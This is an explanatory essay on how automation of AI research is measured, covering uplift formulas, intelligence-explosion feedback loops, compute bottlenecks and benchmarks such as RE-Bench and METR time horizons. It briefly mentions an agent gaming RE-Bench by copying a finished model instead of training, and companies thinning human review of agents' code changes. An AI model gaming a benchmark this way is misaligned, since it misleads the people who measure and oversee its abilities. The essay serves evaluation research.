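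**Human review** raises a different problem, because two companies with the same written procedure can do very different amounts of it. Suppose an agent at each company changes 2,000 lines of training code and an engineer has to approve the change. At one company, the engineer spends an afternoon on it, runs extra tests and sends it back. At the other, the engineer sees that the automatic tests passed and approves it in two minutes. Both companies' records will show a human decision. Chan, Padarath and colleagues distinguish the capacity for oversight from the oversight actually achieved, and point out that a company may skip review because of its cost. The participants who discussed reliability with Owen said that checking an AI's work can cancel out the benefit of using AI if it takes long enough. Companies can therefore save more time by checking less, which gives them a reason to cut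 back on review.

### Research taste

If agents can handle well-specified experiments, it matters a lot who specifies them. Researchers use the term "research taste" for the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing before anyone knows the results. It includes noticing that a question matters, guessing which of several methods will work, and abandoning a project that isn't working. Senior researchers are supposed to have a lot of it, but they find it hard to describe how they make these judgments, which makes research taste hard to test.

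In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write AI safety research proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four people independently scored each group of proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, the estimated agreement between researchers was only 53%. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

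Researchers' agreement rose to 68% after discussion for judgements in which they had strong confidence. The team then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs and raised the estimated agreement to 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal researchers preferred in 60% of the pairs. Almost all the models' results were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing, including those of some models that lead general agent benchmarks.

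This is decent evidence that models were worse than experienced researchers at this task in August 2026, though each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. It is weaker evidence about taste, because the team had to remove the cases on which experts disagreed to get a usable answer key, and good taste may matter most in those cases. The test also measures agreement with researchers, who can all make the same mistake, so a researcher with exceptional taste might score badly on it.

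The alternative is to carry out both ideas and see which works. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment of this kind, in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks and in some cases beat human experts. But this method requires a numerical measure of success, which much of safety research lacks. An assessor looking at ideas with benchmark scores could conclude that AI already has research taste, while one looking at safety proposals could conclude that it doesn't.

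### Epoch AI's list of tasks

Some of these disputes come from treating "research" as a single activity. Economists usually study automation by breaking jobs into tasks, and for American jobs they rely on a public database called O\*NET. According to the National Center for O\*NET Development, it covers 923 occupations with more than 18,750 task statements, or about 20 per occupation.

In June 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho argued in Epoch AI's newsletter that occupational task lists are too coarse for AI research. The closest occupation is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and its first task is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". That could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. An assessor could report that AI helped with this task in both 2023 and 2026 without recording what changed in between.

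Their replacement covers only AI research. It has the six phases that OpenAI later used to sort its own agents' work, from deciding what to do to communicating the results. Each phase is divided into subcategories, which together contain more than sixty tasks. The subcategories of "Run", for example, are monitoring training and evaluation runs, keeping the hardware healthy, and keeping the service reliable for users. They split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times, and they took particular care with tasks that involve taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a promising training recipe. They considered sorting the tasks by stage of training instead, but "writing code for experiments" would have appeared under every stage.

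They rate each task from 0 to 5 by how much of it they think current AI automates. The examples in this table are illustrations and do not come from the taxonomy.

| Rating | What AI contributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A research director divides next month's chips between two teams without using a model |
| 1 | Occasional convenience | A researcher choosing a new direction asks a model for ideas, then decides much as before |
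| 2 | Real help with parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything | A researcher works out why an experiment failed, and a model draws the graphs and suggests causes |
| 3 | Large chunks of the work, under close direction | An agent writes much of the code for running a finished model, and an engineer makes the design choices and joins the pieces together |
| 4 | Most of the task, from a general request | An agent builds and runs an experiment, and a researcher corrects its course and approves the result |
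| 5 | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | An agent watches a training run overnight and restarts it after a hardware fault without waking anyone |

The scale is clearly better than asking whether AI "does research", because two people who disagree can at least identify the task they disagree about. Ratings at either end seem fairly reliable, but those in the upper middle depend on what the human is really doing. If the researcher in the example for rating 4 approves every result without reading it, one assessor will still give a 4 because a person approves the work, and another will give a 5 because that person isn't checking anything.

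Adding up the ratings would be even riskier, because very different companies can have the same average. If every task at a company rates a 3, people are involved in everything. If half the tasks rate a 5 and the other half a 1, the average is still 3, but AI runs half the process alone and the rest depends almost entirely on people.

Denain, Kwon and Ho acknowledge most of this. They call the ratings quite subjective and say they don't know which tasks AI would have to automate to set off an intelligence explosion. Their more basic worry is that future AI systems might improve AI in ways that don't resemble human research at all. A list of what people do now would then leave out the most important change. I think this seriously limits the list's use as a warning, but not its use in describing the present, when agents mostly work inside processes that people designed.

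Better evidence could make the ratings less subjective. Another article from Epoch AI suggests choosing tasks from someone's actual job, giving them to the best available agents, and repeating this regularly as the agents improve. Its author tried the method on their own job. Assessors would still have to judge whether the work is good enough, but they would at least be judging the same work.

### Steps between assistance and full automation

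Other proposals skip the list of tasks and define a few levels of overall ability.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, defines levels by how much AI speeds up research labour. A "3x AI" is as useful to an AI company as having all its employees work three times faster. His definition specifies conditions that others leave open: the baseline is the AI publicly available in January 2023, the company may spend as much on running AI as on salaries, and its staff have had a reasonable time, such as six months, to adapt. He measures labour rather than the pace of progress because progress also depends on the supply of chips, and people who agree about what a model can do may disagree about how much that supply affects progress.

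Even so, two assessors could easily come up with different numbers. No company has ever had employees who work three times faster, so assessors have to imagine the comparison. One might imagine brilliant researchers getting through three times as many ideas, while another might imagine them waiting for the same experiments to finish.

Greenblatt's next landmark is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual work that can be done remotely, at least twice as fast and at no more than five times the cost. He again compares the AI with experts who have only the tools of January 2023. Otherwise, once experts hand most of their work to AI, an assessor would be comparing the AI with itself. One reader objected that many jobs depend on detailed local knowledge, such as knowledge of a particular factory in the chip supply chain. The reader thought AI might need a month to learn such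 a job, so counting these jobs could delay the milestone until long after AI was better at everything important. Greenblatt replied that he meant to exclude such narrow experience and that his definition had not made this clear. He also later wished he had included the full automation of AI research as a separate level, probably a somewhat lower one.

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, does have such a level. Its first milestone is a superhuman coder, which can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The later superhuman AI researcher can do the best human researcher's whole job. These milestones match the line that Owen's interviewees drew between engineering and ideas. They are also demanding, because AI hasn't reached the first if there is even one coding task that only the best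 engineer can do. An assessor who tests a hundred typical tasks might therefore announce a superhuman coder a year before one who looks for exceptions.

OpenAI's two goals, a research intern for September 2026 and an automated AI researcher for March 2028, matter more in practice because the company says it has already met the first. The Information reported that Pachocki spoke in October 2025 of systems that could do intern-level research and, later, more advanced research. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, described the first goal as an "autonomous" research intern that could handle tasks of a few days. When OpenAI declared the goal met in September 2026, it defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

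An AI system can be autonomous and still take some human direction, as human interns do. But whether OpenAI met its goal depends on how much direction is allowed and what share of the tasks the system had to complete, and OpenAI specified neither. Two months later, Udinmwen reported that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours on their own. An assessor who expects an intern to finish an afternoon's work unaided more often than not would conclude that OpenAI had missed its goal, but the same evidence could satisfy an assessor who lets a supervisor step in whenever the agent gets stuck.

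A third way to read "intern" is as a test of preference. Before OpenAI announced that it had met the goal, its researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. A manager can apply this test without defining research, but might prefer the model because it is cheap and available at any hour, even if the human would do better work. "Most tasks" also leaves out the tasks that still need an intern.

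OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is more ambitious but no more precise. The goal is an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision, advances both deep learning and alignment, and makes repeated improvements possible. If the supervisors still have to choose the research, a company could reach this goal without meeting Anthropic's substitution test, which requires models that can replace all the research staff. If they only approve the system's decisions, the goal is very close to full automation.

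## Why can AI do most of the work without progress speeding up as much?

Suppose the researchers at an AI company used to spend half their time writing code, and coding agents now write nearly all of it. The company could accurately report any of the four figures in this table, and people often quote one as if it were another.

| Quantity | Value at the imaginary company |
|---|---|
| Share of the work done by AI | AI writes 90% of the code |
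| Speed-up on one task | A piece of code takes an eighth of the time |
| Uplift | A researcher gets 1.8 times as much done |
| Acceleration | The company's models improve 1.4 times as fast |

The share of code that AI writes doesn't determine how much time it saves. A company where AI writes 90% of the code won't necessarily work ten times as fast, since an engineer who has to check every line may finish no sooner than before. Here the agents speed up coding eightfold, but researchers become only 1.8 times as productive because they also have to plan experiments and interpret results. Progress also depends on computing power, so it becomes only about 1.4 times as fast.

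### Amdahl's law

The 1.8 comes from Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science for how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. If a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes this many times faster:

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

The denominator is the new working time as a share of the old. Suppose a job takes ten hours, five of them coding. If the coding goes eight times as fast, it takes 0.625 hours. The other five hours don't change, so the job takes 5.625 hours, and the overall speedup is 10/5.625, or about 1.8. If the code appeared instantly, the job would still take five hours, so the researcher could never work more than twice as fast.

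If AI can speed up a share s of the work, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − s). That limit is 2 times when AI can speed up half of the work, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. The last few tasks that AI can't do therefore have a disproportionate effect on the overall speedup.

In the formula, *s* is the share of time that coding took before AI, which is easy to confuse with the share it takes now. In the example, coding now takes 0.625 of 5.625 hours, or 11%. Someone who surveyed the researchers today and used 11% for *s* would calculate a speed-up of 1.1 and miss most of the gain.

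### When one kind of work can replace another

Amdahl's law assumes that every result needs the same mix of coding and other work as before. But people may change how they do research when code takes little effort to produce. Someone who used to spend two days deciding which of ten ideas to build can now have agents build all ten, replacing some of the thinking with code.

Economists describe this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how readily people switch from one thing to another when the relative cost changes. If σ is 0.5 and code becomes 10% cheaper compared with other work, researchers use about 5% more of it relative to that work. In an analysis of Anthropic's productivity published on METR's website, Thomas Kwa (2026) illustrates the extremes with left and right shoes, which are complements because a second left shoe is useless without a right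 one, and with butter and margarine, which are substitutes.

For a researcher who spent a share β of the time on code before AI, and for whom coding has become *g* times faster, Kwa's formula for uplift is:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

When σ is 0, this expression is Amdahl's law. When σ is exactly 1, the expression is undefined, and a simpler one called Cobb-Douglas, U = g^β, applies instead. If researchers spend half their time on code and coding agents make that work eight times faster, uplift is 1.8 if σ is 0, 2.2 if it is 0.5, 2.8 if it is 1 and 4.5 if it is 2. The same assumptions about coding agents can therefore give estimates of researchers' uplift that differ by a factor of two and a half, depending on σ.

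### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. This figure measures the amount of code rather than coding speed, so it reflects both how fast people code and how much of their day they choose to spend on it. That choice is helpful because it gives some evidence of how useful they find the extra code.

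| Elasticity of substitution | Implied speed-up on code | Share of time now spent on code | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

Uplift hardly varies in these results, even though the implied speed-ups differ widely. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will have moved most of their hours to that other work, so they can produce eight times as much code only if the agents are extremely fast. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all day coding, and a more modest speed-up is enough. The stability is partly luck, because σ has almost no effect on the estimate when output has risen about 7.4-fold, which is close to eight.

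If the new code is as useful as the old, the figure also rules out the strictest form of Amdahl's law, in which code and other work must stay in fixed proportion. Even if writing code took no time, a researcher who had spent half the day on it could at most double the other work, so code output could at most double too.

AI probably speeds up routine scripts more than the code for an important training run. When Kwa accounted for this, the estimate fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. His central guess for the uplift from coding agents alone is about 2.5, though he notes that others at METR disagree.

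Much of the disagreement is about whether a line of code is as useful as it used to be. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift to roughly 1.8–2.1. Kwa replies that AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the baseline, so wordiness can't explain much of the later rise to eight times. But people also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, and Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing a project's dependencies. If code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it is nearly worthless, the amount of useful code has risen only 2.7-fold, and the Cobb-Douglas estimate is 1.6.

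The calculation also depends on researchers dividing their time in the way that most helps research. If they do, the large amount of code they produce is evidence that code is valuable to them. Someone who doubts that code can replace so much careful thought could instead conclude that researchers are writing too much of it, because it is fun or because managers can count it. The amount of code alone doesn't show which interpretation is right. Kwa's estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that AI helps only with code. A 1.3-fold speed-up on other work would raise 2.83 to 3.2. An uplift of around two therefore seems plausible, but the code figure alone doesn't establish it.

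### From uplift to acceleration

In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its technical staff estimated how much more productive they were with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, than with no AI. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the answers varied widely and averaged about fourfold. Yet the company estimated that the model had less than a twofold effect on the overall rate of progress. Doubling that rate through productivity alone would, it estimated, take about a fortyfold uplift, roughly ten times what staff reported. Its main reason was that progress also depends on compute, which researchers need to test promising ideas at scale. It also expects returns to diminish as research effort grows.

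Others think that much less would be enough. Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher whose "3x AI" came up earlier, has suggested a rough rule, which Kwa uses:

speed-up of research = (uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

If compute is held constant, research doubles in speed when the uplift is 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. An uplift of 2.83 gives a speed-up of 1.77, and the uplift of 1.8 in the opening example gives the speed-up of 1.4 reported there.

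The two estimates are hard to reconcile. Under Greenblatt's rule, an uplift of four would more than double the speed of research. For an uplift of forty to only double it, the exponent would have to be about 0.19 instead of 0.55, and an uplift of four would then speed up progress by a factor of 1.3. Anthropic did not publish the exponent it used, so outsiders can't check which is closer. Greenblatt also doubts the survey figure. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he points out that the figure, taken literally, would mean AI is as valuable to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes. If that were true, he would expect powerful AI much sooner.

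Some of the gap may come from what Anthropic means by progress. In Anthropic's calculation, compute and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in an ordinary year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, so effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

AI that speeds up software research does little to increase the supply of chips in the same year. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to become 81/3 = 27 times as efficient, which is three ordinary years of improvement (3 × 3 × 3). **Software research would therefore have to go three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast.** Under Greenblatt's rule, this takes an uplift of about 7.4 instead of 3.5, which is closer to forty but still well short of it.

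Kwa is uneasy about leaving extra compute out of the calculation. Suppose a company's compute grew eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.5. The rule would give a research speed-up of 5.1, even though AI's contribution had only just reached two. The 5.1 figure probably overstates the effect on progress, because companies have long needed more compute every year just to maintain their pace.

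### Diminishing returns and the feedback loop

AI companies have also needed more researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. In older industries such as farming and semiconductors, steady progress has also taken more and more research, because people find the easy improvements first.

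Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before, and a team's latest doubling took a year. With the same effort, the next three would take two, four and eight years. If AI makes the team four times as productive, they would take six months, a year and two years. A single jump in uplift therefore speeds up progress at first, but progress then slows again. To keep up the faster pace, the team would have to keep growing or its AI would have to keep getting better.

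This changes if AI systems make up the whole research team. When efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The next doubling is twice as hard, but twice as many researchers are working on it, so it takes the same time as the last. If each doubling were only 1.5 times as hard as the one before, each would take less time, and progress would accelerate without any new chips.

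Researchers describe this balance with a number *r*, which is roughly how many times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Progress fades if *r* is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that the evidence points to a feedback loop that could overcome diminishing returns. A later analysis of three areas of AI research, cited by Chan, Winter and colleagues, produced central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9.

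Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate how much progress would speed up if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed it down. They start with efficiency doubling every 4.5 months. On the averaged estimates, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. After eight or nine doublings, or about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast, and a year of today's progress would take about five weeks.

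The estimates of *r* are too uncertain to support much confidence in that timetable. For two of the three areas, the 90% intervals include values below 1, at which the loop would fade. Some past gains credited to software may also have depended on rapid growth in compute, which would make the estimates too high for a loop that runs on software alone. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, which could make them too low.

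### Would a shortage of compute stop the loop?

Even a company with millions of AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, among others, think compute limits runaway software progress. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that AI will affect the economy mainly by doing ordinary work across many industries. Davidson replied to the compute argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, calling it the best objection to a software explosion.

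The disagreement is again about the elasticity of substitution (σ), this time between research labour and compute. If the two have equal weight, σ is 0.7 and the supply of chips is fixed, ten times as much labour would raise research output 2.4-fold, and unlimited labour would raise it only about fivefold. So compute can limit research output but still allow a large acceleration first. If σ is above 1, more labour can keep raising output without limit.

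Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute had become much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, as would be expected if compute can replace labour. This gave a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes and an intelligence explosion at least possible.

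They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers learn little from small experiments and need tests that grow along with the company's largest models. Experiments on that scale had become more expensive even though each calculation had become cheaper, and companies had kept paying for them. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for left and right shoes. If the elasticity is about zero, a software explosion is implausible, because it would require ideas to get easier to find as research advanced.

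These opposite answers came from the same 27 observations, and the data are weak. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year. They warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed a lot. They also had to estimate many of the salaries. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the earlier findings as inconclusive.

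The answer depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size test would need. A fixed advantage like this doesn't remove the limit in Whitfill and Wu's second model, but the limit would loosen if AI kept getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, but this doesn't help in the second model, because the same algorithms improve the main training run in equal proportion and the experiments have to scale with it.

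### Newer estimates from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid much of this argument by measuring the whole loop. They look for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress with no growth in staff or chips. They measure capability with Epoch AI's capability index, a single score fitted to a model's results on many benchmarks.

Their calculation follows a small improvement around the loop:

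- On historical growth rates, 1% more research effort makes algorithms about 1% more efficient.
- Algorithms that are 1% more efficient raise the next model's score by about 0.065 points.
- To sustain the loop, those 0.065 points must add at least another 1% to research effort, so a full point must add about 15% (1/6.5).

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by taking Anthropic's fourfold uplift at face value. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when the uplift from AI was not clearly above zero. A fourfold increase in productivity over 16 points is about 9% per point. Because this is below the required 15%, they conclude that the loop was not yet sustaining itself, though they think it is getting stronger.

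The conclusion is fairly sensitive to how fast algorithms improve. They assume a threefold gain in efficiency each year, which puts the requirement at 15%. If the gain is tenfold, Epoch AI's best guess, the requirement falls to about 7%, and the observed 9% would exceed it. But they also think the fourfold uplift is very likely too high, and it covers only the human part of research. Weighting the uplift by Greenblatt's 0.55 reduces the 9% to about 5%. The answer "not yet" therefore looks reasonable, but the margin is small given how uncertain the inputs are.

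An acceleration could also begin and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. If kernels currently reach half of the maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double their speed. And if AI speeds up one part of an algorithm but not another, the unimproved part comes to take up most of the computing time, as Amdahl's law again implies. They also think AI may advance much faster at work that computers can check, such as optimising code, than at messier tasks.

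The speedup also depends on how quickly people's share of the work shrinks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research tasks as complements, so work that only people can do holds back everything else. But each advance in AI also reduces the share of those tasks, and halving that share doubles the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law. This is a serious objection to treating today's hard-to-automate tasks as a permanent limit, although the model doesn't cover the compute needed for experiments.

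### How the same data can support opposite forecasts

Better data may not settle the argument, at least not in time to be useful. Toner and colleagues describe a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where participants talked past one another because they pictured automation differently. Some expected gains to compound into an explosion, and others expected research to become highly automated while capabilities levelled off. People who had Amdahl's law in mind thought the tasks AI can't do would limit the pace. In the "expanding pie" view, progress may be very fast but keeps creating new kinds of work for people.

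According to Toner and colleagues, it will be hard to tell in advance whether progress will be fast or slow, because people who expect either one can explain away results that seem to contradict them. In 2025, for example, leading models were still bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign that the models lacked general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict a sudden improvement once better ones arrived. Similarly, if AI takes over more research tasks every month, one person might conclude that full automation is getting closer, and another that AI is using up the tasks that are easy to specify and check.

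Some of the disputed quantities could be measured directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly give research teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. This would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

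## What do tests on research tasks measure?

Before AI can speed up its own development, it has to be able to do AI research. The simplest way to check this is to give a model a research task and score the result. Outsiders can run such tests without access to a company's private records and repeat them whenever a new model comes out. But scores have risen so fast that test developers struggle to make the tests hard enough. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

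### The first research benchmarks

MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in October 2024, consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model from a set of data. In one competition, the task is to predict how quickly mRNA vaccines break down. The agent reads the instructions, trains models on the data and submits its predictions, and OpenAI compares its score with those of the original entrants. The main result is the share of competitions in which the agent would have won at least a bronze medal, which in a large competition means finishing in the top tenth. OpenAI's o1-preview did this in 16.9% of the competitions with one attempt at each, and in 34.1% with eight.

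The people in this comparison are a mix of hobbyists and professionals, and many had weeks or months to work on their entries. METR's RE-Bench, released a month later, has a more controlled comparison. It has seven open-ended engineering tasks, and 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at them under much the same conditions as the agents.

Whether the AI agents or the human experts scored higher depended on the time allowed. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test an idea much faster than a person, but they gained less from extra time. A reader in 2024 could therefore have cited these results as evidence that either group was better at AI research.

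One of the RE-Bench tasks is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, which means training an existing model a little further on new examples. The agent gets the script, a machine with graphics chips, and an instruction to make the script run as fast as possible without changing what it produces. The agent might first time each part of the script and find that the chips sit idle while data loads. It would then fix this, run the script again, check that the resulting model still matches the one from the original script closely enough, and look for the next delay.

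The score depends on the logarithm of the final running time. METR sets the scale so that the unmodified script scores 0 and a reference solution by an expert scores 1. Suppose the script takes 300 seconds at the start and 100 seconds in the reference solution. An agent that gets it down to *t* seconds then scores:

ln(300/*t*) / ln(300/100)

The score is 0.63 for a running time of 150 seconds and 1.63 for 50 seconds. Each halving of the time adds 0.63 points, and an agent can score above 1 by beating the expert's solution. An agent could also get a high score by copying a finished model without training anything, so METR has to check how the agent achieved its result. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot uplift trial in which people worked with AI on a task of the same kind.

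OpenAI's PaperBench, from April 2025, comes closer to testing a whole research project. The agent has to reproduce the results of a recent machine learning paper, writing all the code itself without seeing the original code. The benchmark uses 20 papers, and OpenAI worked with their authors to divide the replications into 8,316 small requirements. One experiment might have separate requirements for preparing the data, implementing the method, running it, and getting a result that agrees with the paper. Another AI model grades the work, and the agent's score is the weighted share of requirements it has met.

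The best agent in the first tests, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. On three of the papers, people with doctoral-level training in machine learning reached 41% after 48 hours, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1. Partial credit makes these scores hard to interpret, because an agent can earn many points for plausible code without reproducing any results.

In all three benchmarks, someone else has already decided what is worth doing. Kaggle supplies the question, the data and the scoring rule, and a PaperBench agent starts from an idea that is known to work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that current benchmarks mostly test software engineering and do little to measure how well agents come up with research ideas or choose between them.

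### How METR computes a time horizon

A medal rate on MLE-bench and a rubric score on PaperBench have no common unit, so METR converts results into human working time. Its current collection, described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), has 228 tasks in software, machine learning and cyber security, including tasks from RE-Bench, tasks from a larger set called HCAST, and some short software tasks.

METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to work as quickly as they can, and it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours, the square root of 2 × 8. An agent then attempts every task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and METR fits a curve to the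 results. The curve can be written as:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half.

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, *h* is about 12 hours, and a *b* of about 0.6 matches METR's published figures. With these values, the curve gives the model an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person 70 minutes, 50% on tasks that take 12 hours, and 33% on tasks that take 40 hours. METR also publishes the 80% horizon, but calculates it from the same curve and has warned that improvement on the hardest tasks can lower it (METR, 2026).

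A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among 12-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager can't tell from the time horizon which of these groups a new task belongs to.

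The people METR times are also new to each project. METR says a two-hour task is best understood as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. An engineer who has worked on the same code for a year might need much less time, so a 40-hour horizon does not necessarily equal a week of work by an AI company's own staff.

METR originally found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Growth has been faster recently, although the estimated rate depends on the choice of tasks. For models released since 2023, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days with its old tasks and 131 days with its current ones. The change of tasks also lowered the estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%.

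The estimate of the growth rate is still more robust than the estimate of any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times about as large as the differences between people could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%, because a task that someone gave up on after six hours probably takes longer than six hours.

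Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026) refitted the data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of the time humans take increases. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in time horizons in earlier years may overstate how fast AI improved.

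### Why the long tasks ran out

The figures in this table come from METR's data file, as compiled by Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
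| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

METR described the Mythos Preview result more cautiously as "at least 16 hours", because it considers measurements above that length unreliable with these tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and only five would take 16 hours or more. If a model succeeds at nearly all the tasks, many curves fit the results about equally well, which is why the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than ten times the lower end.

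The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR has timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and relies on estimates for the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains why she did not take the exact figure for Opus 4.6 literally. In January, before she joined METR, her median forecast was that the leading model would have a 24-hour time horizon at the end of 2026. By early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, although she also thought the test could barely distinguish between the newest models.

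Longer tasks are expensive to make. To time three successful human attempts at a 40-hour task, METR would have to pay for at least 120 hours of skilled work, plus any failed attempts. Longer tasks are also less realistic, because all of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that last for months involve other people. METR asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI system can replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the job with no feedback at all. The tasks can't settle this because none involves a continuing exchange with a person.

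METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in its update of 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is a little over twice the estimate for Mythos Preview, so the new result roughly fits the earlier trend.

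### Tests that developers run on themselves

Developers can make tests from their own unpublished work, which outsiders can't easily use. Many of Anthropic's tests are optimisation tasks. In one, the model has to speed up a program that trains a small language model on ordinary processors. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude Opus 4.5 made it about 16 times as fast in 2025. The task has no maximum score, but Anthropic had not estimated how long a person would need to reach 16 times, so the human comparison stopped being informative.

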